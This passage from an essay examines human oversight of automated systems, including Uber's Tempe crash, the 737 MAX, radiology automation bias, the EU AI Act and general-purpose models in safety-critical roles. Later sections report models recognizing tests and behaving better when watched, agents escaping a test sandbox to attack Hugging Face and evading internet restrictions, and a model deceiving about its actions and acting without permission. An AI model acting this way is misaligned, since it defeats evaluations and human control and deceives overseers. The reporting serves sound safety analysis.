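| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
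| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was the main safeguard during that delay, but the car didn't alert her until the delay had ended. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed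 it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The operator could probably have prevented the death. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 52 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 2.6 seconds at that speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of her time looking down at the place where she had put her phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes.

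The NTSB describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and blames Uber for having no adequate means of preventing it, so the crash can't be put down only to one employee doing her job badly. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her performance the previous year. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something, which left even an attentive person little time.

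Uber had also relied on her in place of an automatic safeguard. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

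### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Programmers wrote the rules for MCAS, the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes; it did not learn them from data. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died.

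Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with such a fault. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would readily recognize the fault and act immediately to correct it. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had settled on a reaction time of four seconds or less (Aviation Week, *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*). That helped to place the failure in the "major" class, where regulators tolerate a rate 10,000 times higher than they do for a catastrophic one. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and judged the result catastrophic. Six internal Boeing documents noted this over several years (CBS News), but the company never told the regulator.

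In the crashes, MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds. A pilot who reacted within four seconds would have stopped it less than halfway through, but one who took ten would have had to recover from the whole movement.

Boeing's later simulator tests also made the fault too easy to recognize. They reproduced the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots got none of the other warnings it would set off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while the instruments on the two sides disagreed about speed and altitude. The Indonesian crew noticed the nose dropping and corrected it more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not cut power to the motor moving the tail, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

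The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, but they cut the power, flew by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was still so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The power then seems to have come back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots could sometimes save the aircraft, but Boeing's safety assessment depended on their doing so almost every time.

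### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A radiologist checking a program's suggestion has more time than a pilot, but she may still accept it when the scan shows it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

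| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. If the same percentages held for a program that was right 90% of the time, these readers would give the correct rating about 79% of the time, less often than the program alone.

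The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and didn't test the radiologists reading unaided, so it doesn't show how many of the errors they would have made anyway. The mistakes in the study also didn't harm any patients. People also make the opposite error of rejecting a program's correct advice because it comes from a program. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of this. A supervisor has to avoid both errors, and telling her to be more sceptical makes her less likely to accept wrong advice but risks making her reject more correct advice.

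### Whether doctors lose the skill they need

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. After four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021, their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared these with colonoscopies the same doctors had done before the software arrived. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

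The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them, such as the workload, could explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but their detection rate afterwards was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

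The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The range of uncertainty for the experienced Norwegians runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss of two to five points would fit both studies, if their measures are comparable. The software hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more growths, so they may have relied on it too little to become dependent on it. On average, they did their colonoscopies without AI at the end of the trial only about a year after their first ones in it. Neither study included people who had trained with AI from the start. Bainbridge worried about such people in 1983, when former manual operators supervised most automated plants and still had skills that their successors would never learn.

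### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the two working together did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed the people, adding them made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In one experiment with photographs of birds, people identified 81% correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. People probably need to know a subject well to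 tell which of the AI's answers to reject, and the people judging hotel reviews were barely better than guessing.

More recent medical results follow a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. AI helped much more with finding things in images. In one trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

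These experiments measure average accuracy, but a supervisor's main job may be to prevent rare disasters. A pilot might make an autopilot's flying slightly less smooth but, once in her career, stop it from hitting a mountain. In a study of average performance she would appear to make the flying worse, even though she is well worth having. Nobody has run an experiment large enough to measure that benefit because such disasters are so rare, just as a few million miles of driving are too few to measure a car's death rate.

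### Oversight as reassurance

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and made roughly this argument:

1. Governments want to use algorithms whose errors or biases would otherwise be hard to defend.
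2. The policies permit this as long as a person can review or overrule the result.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this well.
4. So the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe, and lets the officials who chose the system shift responsibility to the staff who use it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The agency would submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

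The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is strongest in the kind of case Green studied, where an official uses a score to decide about bail or benefits. The evidence from the Polish, Norwegian and German doctors is more mixed. A supervisor who catches half of a program's mistakes is also useful if the program is going to be used anyway. Green's best reply is that the program might not have been used without a supervisor. That will be true in some cases and not others, but it fits Tempe, where Uber could hardly have put software that wasn't designed to handle jaywalkers on a public road at night without someone behind the wheel.

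In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's accident falls on the human operator, who had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

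In Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, because she had looked at her phone when her job was to watch the road. Elish's idea applies even when the operator is at fault, and it explains why punishing her alone would not fix the one-second delay, the missing second operator or the disabled brakes. Courts can also divide the blame, as a Florida jury did in 2025 over a death involving Tesla's Autopilot.

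### Where supervision works better

Some people who study accidents think this discussion is too gloomy about humans. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, though few safety measures would work without people who adapt to the unexpected. The physicist and the operator who tracked down the Therac-25's fault in Texas are a good example.

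Bainbridge thought supervision could work under the right conditions. If a process changes slowly, the operator has several minutes to find out what is wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine can stop by itself and wait for the operator. But if a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response, she thought they should not build the plant unless the consequences of failure were acceptable. She also recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

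A supervisor needs information that the machine lacks, too, which the physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals in Utah don't have.

Another approach is to have the AI system refer uncertain cases to a person, so that nobody has to watch it. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a program to decide, for each mammogram, whether to accept an AI's reading or pass the case to doctors. On past British screening data, this reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. The doctors see a steady supply of difficult cases, which should keep them attentive and their skills sharp. But the method works only if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong. If a detector classifies a woman in a wheelchair as a shopping trolley with high confidence, it will not refer the case to a person.

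Robotaxi companies use remote assistance in much the same way. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, the car stops or slows down and sends a question to a staff member, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a route. The car still does the driving. This avoids the problem in Tempe, because nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful travel, but it can't prevent a collision that is one second away. A car that mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one also won't request help, because its software hasn't detected a problem.

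One person can help many cars as long as they don't all need help at once. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 1,000 would need 30 helpers on average, and 46 would nearly always be enough if the cars needed help independently of one another. If a power cut like the one in San Francisco left a third of the cars waiting at junctions with no working traffic lights, the company would need more than 300 helpers.

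### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, but its high-risk category includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

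- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that an organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

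The power to override or stop a system is the easiest of these to provide. A hospital can authorize a nurse to ignore a triage score, and doing so takes no special skill, but noticing when she should is much harder. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in how AI works still followed a model's wrong advice. A stop button is useful for a system that can stop safely, as a triage program can if staff are ready to assess patients themselves, but it would have done little to help the crews of the two Boeings.

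Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than the presence of a human supervisor, because it also places duties on the companies that design the system. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could provide clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and its overseers could still miss most of the dangerous mistakes.

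Companies could plant errors to measure how many their human overseers catch. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly put wrong triage scores into practice cases. Overseers who caught all of 60 planted errors would show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 5% of errors like those. They might do worse with real errors, which may be harder to spot and much rarer. Bainbridge also warned that planting too many errors would make operators distrust the machine.

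## Whether general-purpose AI models can be given safety-critical work

Software that drives a robotaxi or looks for disease in a retina does one job. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a vast range of text and images and will attempt almost any task a user describes. When a company gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that controls other machines, it becomes an agent that can work through a long task by itself.

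In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) considers two uses in which a general-purpose AI model would directly control something dangerous: choosing treatments in healthcare, and turning a passenger's spoken instructions into a car's movements. Alexander, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, thinks both could be extremely dangerous because generative AI has almost none of the guarantees engineers expect of safety-critical software. There are three separate reasons to share his doubt: nobody can list the situations the model will face, it fails too often on long tasks, and it sometimes acts against its instructions.

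### No fixed job to test

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around a system, with the parts they control inside and the environment outside. If they draw it too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too large, they have to answer for things they can't control. Then they fix the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. Both steps are easy for a campus shuttle that drives one route by day.

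Long, a doctoral student at York, argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system raises unsolved scientific problems. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to manage its blood supplies. The agent might write a new program, order from a website it has never used, and pass part of the job to another agent. It is hard to say whether the program, the website or the other agent belongs inside the system's boundary, and the operating conditions include whatever the staff ask for next.

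Robots that follow open-ended instructions also can't always stop safely when something goes wrong. A driverless car can usually slow down and stop, but a robot lifting a patient out of bed can't safely freeze halfway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, concludes that no response is safe in every situation, and it limits any claim of trustworthiness to a particular machine, set of tasks and environment. On that view, nobody can certify a general-purpose model itself, only a particular use of it.

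### Errors on long tasks

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Carchidi (2026) sets two minimum conditions for using a model in safety-critical work: its outputs must be accurate, and the same input must always produce the same output. He cites Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot and autonomous systems researcher, who argues that language models meet neither condition. The second condition matters less than the first. Engineers can remove most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output, but this does not make the model safer if it gives the same wrong drug dose every time.

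Small error rates add up on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a task of 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Now suppose a much better agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. If its failures come at a constant rate, that rate is

ln 2 / 16 ≈ 0.043 per hour

or about one failure every 23 hours of work. The aviation target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which is 43 million times lower. Engineers would have to halve the agent's failure rate more than 25 times to reach it. Even if they managed that every four months, it would take over eight years, and testing could not confirm the last several improvements.

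This comparison overstates the danger from the agent, because most of its failures would be harmless. If only one in 10,000 could kill someone, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 4,300. The agent might also check its own work, and a simple guard could block some of the dangerous mistakes. But the gap would still be large, and greater capability doesn't automatically close it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, which engineers could check more easily.

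### Models that recognize a test

A car's record of 275 million miles without a death is good evidence of its safety only if the car would drive the same way when nobody was testing it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to clean their exhaust fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The worry about general-purpose models is that training could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

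In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, in which a model hides something important from the people using it, for example by secretly breaking a rule. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of principles that forbid this. In a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

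However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it expressed awareness of being tested and more common if it didn't. The researchers could not rule out that the models behaved better after training partly because they recognized more tests.

Other work suggests that more models have this problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its behaviour without substantial further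 experiments.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model never breaks a certain safety rule when it recognizes a test, and otherwise breaks it with probability q. If it recognizes a fraction r of the tests, the testers will observe violations at a rate of

(1 − r)q

but in real use the rate will be q. After 3,000 tests without a violation, the usual statistical rule puts the observed rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the model recognized 90% of the tests, that shows only that q is below one in 100. If it recognized 99% of them, the limit is one in ten. If it recognized all of them, the tests would provide no information about q, however many the testers ran.

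The testers also don't know r. They can count the cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Distribution shift is easier to deal with, because engineers who learn that a detector works poorly in rain can test it in more rain.

People also behave differently in tests. A learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and society lets her drive afterwards because the police and insurers keep collecting evidence. Monitoring a model in use can also provide such evidence, if a first failure would not do too much harm. For some narrow jobs, testers can also feed the model recordings of real cases, so that the input looks the same as in real use. This works for a program that suggests a diagnosis from a scan, but not for an agent that works for days, because testers have to simulate everything that responds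 to its actions.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Agents that know they are being tested can therefore behave worse. The calculation above covers only one way test results can mislead.

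In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

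None of these agents controlled a machine that could kill anyone, so the incidents don't show how often an agent would harm a patient or a passenger. They do show failures that would matter in safety-critical work. If an agent falsely reports that it has checked a patient's kidney results, the doctor who approves the prescription has less protection than she thinks. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is partly reassuring, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before release. But the new model was worse than the old one in ways that matter for safety, so one version's good record is weak evidence that the next will be safe. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on training to make its models behave as intended.

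### Safety engineering without its thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf, who assessed nuclear and other safety-critical systems before becoming chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies of borrowing the words of safety engineering without its standards. She and Sarah Myers West set out the charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

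1. In nuclear power or aviation, calling a system safe means that its risk is below a level society has accepted.
2. Nobody has agreed on such levels for general-purpose AI.
3. AI companies and allied organizations have filled the gap with their own definitions, which they justify by pointing to an arms race and to speculative threats to human existence.
4. So they can call a model safe on evidence that would not be enough for any other safety-critical system.

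York's safety engineers have found some of the same faults in the safety cases that AI companies and their allies have started to write. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases for general-purpose models concentrate on release, when developers argue that the finished model is safe because their tests found nothing bad. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case that depends mainly on testing is especially weak if the model can tell when it is being tested.

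Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues that defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A company could show that its model will never cause a disaster of that size without showing that it won't give one patient a fatal dose. A hospital therefore needs a separate safety case for its own use of the model.

Feakins and colleagues want to improve these safety cases. They recommend a log of every known hazard, evidence from the whole life of a model, and industry standards for particular dangers. They accept that mathematical proof will probably be difficult for networks this complex. They also find Apollo and OpenAI's reduction of covert actions familiar, because it lowers a risk but leaves some that somebody has to accept. The size of the remaining risk is uncertain because models can be aware that they are being tested.

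OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents with its own guidelines, published on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document their safeguards before continuing a large run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for records that nobody can alter and monitoring that can pause a run. Developers would also track how often a model recognizes tests, and stop if the rate exceeded a limit they had set.

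This partly addresses York's complaint that developers leave out the training stage. But the guidelines don't cover the model's use inside or outside the company, which is the stage when a patient or passenger would encounter it. They also don't address Khlaaf's question about how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that outsiders can't verify the company's own figures. These levels limit what a model can do before it needs more safeguards, while the aviation thresholds Khlaaf has in mind limit how often a system may kill people.

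*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) asks Congress to ban AI from defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport unless it meets certain conditions. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose 3,000 members study how people work with machines, published the paper after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Under its proposal, people must be able to see what the system is doing and plans to do, and must remain in charge of it. The system's makers must protect it from manipulation and test it in the setting where it will be used, including whether its supervisors can detect its errors.

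Testing the supervisors along with the machine is a useful demand, since many safety assessments assume that the supervisors will catch mistakes. One drawback of the proposed ban is that it applies to all AI, so a breast-screening program with a large trial behind it would face the same law as an untested chatbot. Another is that somebody must still decide what result is good enough for a system to count as "carefully tested".

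### Giving the model a smaller job

Some developers respond to doubts about general-purpose models by using one for a single, limited job. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes driving software with a component trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. One part of the software quickly combines the car's sensor data, while the Gemini-based part helps interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it.

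The argument for this design is that a model trained on much of the internet has information about burning vehicles even if the company's cars have rarely encountered one. This general knowledge could reduce the harm from distribution shift, the main weakness of narrower networks. The design also addresses much of the first and third doubts, because the car keeps its defined operating domain, the model can't send emails or run programs, and engineers can test it on recordings from real streets.

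This design does not remove the need to measure reliability. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, months after the company described the design. Waymo's overall crash record is still the best evidence about its cars, whatever kind of model they contain.

Engineers could limit spoken commands in the same way. If a passenger says "stop here" on a railway crossing, the language model could turn her words into one of a few approved requests, and the ordinary driving software could keep the car moving until it was clear of the tracks. A misunderstanding would then usually cause inconvenience instead of a crash. Alexander still wants laboratory research, standards shared across industries and new methods of safety analysis first, and he thinks the road to such uses "will be, and should be, long".

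Alexander is also cautious about letting a model write a safety analysis, even though the model controls nothing in that role. Engineers analyze hazards largely to learn something new about their system. A model could produce a convincing list of hazards while the engineers learned nothing, and a reviewer reading the list could not tell that this had happened.

### AI in power stations and waterworks

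Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical machinery, such as pumps, valves and turbines. In December 2025 American and allied security agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings, because such models may not be reliable enough. They also advise operators to understand an AI system's risks, decide whether a use justifies them, test the system, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

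That advice still allows a model to summarize maintenance records or predict when a pump will wear out. Many plants already have a simple, separate controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, and a model that adjusts the process can't easily defeat it. But if an agent can change the controller's settings, the plant no longer has an independent safeguard.

Attackers are a further danger. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) regards AI in these systems as a new target, while attackers also use AI to find weaknesses faster. The agency advises operators to assume that an intruder may already be inside and to keep verifying every user and device. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the NSA and two other agencies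 also listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents in which an agent itself misbehaves.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, several large banks and the NSA's internal network. The air traffic failure came closest to endangering lives, because it disrupted radar and communications. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures, and that all landed safely. The agency counted about 12,500 cancelled flights that day. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, puts the figure for the disruption at more than 18,000.

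The organizations' explanations, collected in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) and FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*, mostly point to ordinary faults, although many people suspected AI. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports evidence that AI played an indirect role in some of these faults.

| System | Stated cause | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | An old software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft denies that AI or agents were involved |
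| Air traffic control, 13 November | A replacement router and a flood of data; officials still had no clear root cause four days later | The transportation secretary says the agency's AI tool, SMART, played no role |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Senator Mark Warner's office links the bank outages to badly applied patches |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Problems during scheduled maintenance | Warner's office gives the same explanation |

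AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies rush to patch them before attackers can exploit them. Forlini notes that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. One executive told her that a person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. She also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that such patches were to blame.

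Nobody has shown that an AI system directly caused any of these outages. The indirect explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, but it rests mostly on second-hand accounts of what they told Congress, and their public statements don't mention AI. The number of failures in one week is weak evidence of an attack or a rogue agent, because pressure to patch could cause several unrelated failures at about the same time. Some observers argued that the timing couldn't be a coincidence, but a rumour of a global cyberattack on 17 November had made people quick to connect one outage with another.

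### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent accidents in complicated systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that it can't when a system's parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too quickly for people to stop it. In such systems, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, as they did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding connections. Microsoft's outage fits this description well, because the bug had been in its servers since July but caused a global failure only when traffic rose and capacity fell.

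Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, a nuclear plant and American air traffic control, and reached a more optimistic view, known as high reliability theory. These organizations had far fewer accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. The researchers credited constant training, backup staff, honest reporting of small errors, leaders who put safety first, and junior workers with the authority to stop an operation. They would expect results like the safe landing of 3,500 aircraft during the November failure.

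The theories are hard to test against each other. A believer in normal accidents can say that a system with no accidents just hasn't had one yet, and a believer in high reliability can say that any organization that has an accident wasn't reliable after all. Scott Sagan tried to test them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many dangerous near misses that he favoured Perrow's theory, although none of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

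Perrow's theory predicts accidents when general-purpose models are used in infrastructure, even if each model has passed its tests, because agents, patches and old equipment will interact in ways nobody tested. Adding a second model to monitor the first could increase the danger if both make the same mistakes. High reliability theory predicts far fewer accidents at organizations that train staff well and investigate small errors than at others using the same model. But the organizations La Porte studied knew their technology thoroughly and changed it cautiously. That is hard to do with a model that its developer can't fully explain and may replace within months, so even this more optimistic theory gives little support for rapid adoption.

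Patching may provide an early comparison of the two theories. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the wave of repairs to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. A high reliability theorist would expect outages per thousand patches to fall too, especially at companies that try each patch on a few machines first. Perrow would also expect this practice to help, because it gives people time to stop a failure before it spreads. But he would still expect some serious outages, even at the most careful companies, as long as their systems stayed so closely connected.

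## Whether AI may decide to use lethal force

A weapon is meant to kill, whereas a car or a medical program kills people when something goes wrong. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The laws of war require whoever uses such a weapon to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

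Opponents of autonomous weapons often combine two objections. One is that AI is not yet reliable enough and would kill too many of the wrong people. The other is that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Suppose careful trials showed that an autonomous weapon wrongly killed half as many civilians as soldiers doing the same job. That would largely answer the first objection, but people who hold the second would still oppose the weapon.

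### Dignity, moral judgment and responsibility

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the objection from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone in war is permissible only if it respects that person's dignity.
2. Respect requires somebody to consider whether this person has to die, and to be able to decide against it.
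3. A machine can process data about a person but can't understand what a death means.
4. So a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as an object, even if the victim is a lawful target.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with ordinary warfare. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the individuals there. A defender can reply that the crew's commander could have considered them, while nobody could if the machine chose. But civilians near a battle may care more about surviving than about who decides. If a machine halved the number of civilians killed, treating dignity as an absolute bar would mean accepting twice as many civilian deaths to avoid having a machine choose whom to kill. Dignity seems better understood as one reason against these weapons, which saving enough lives could outweigh.

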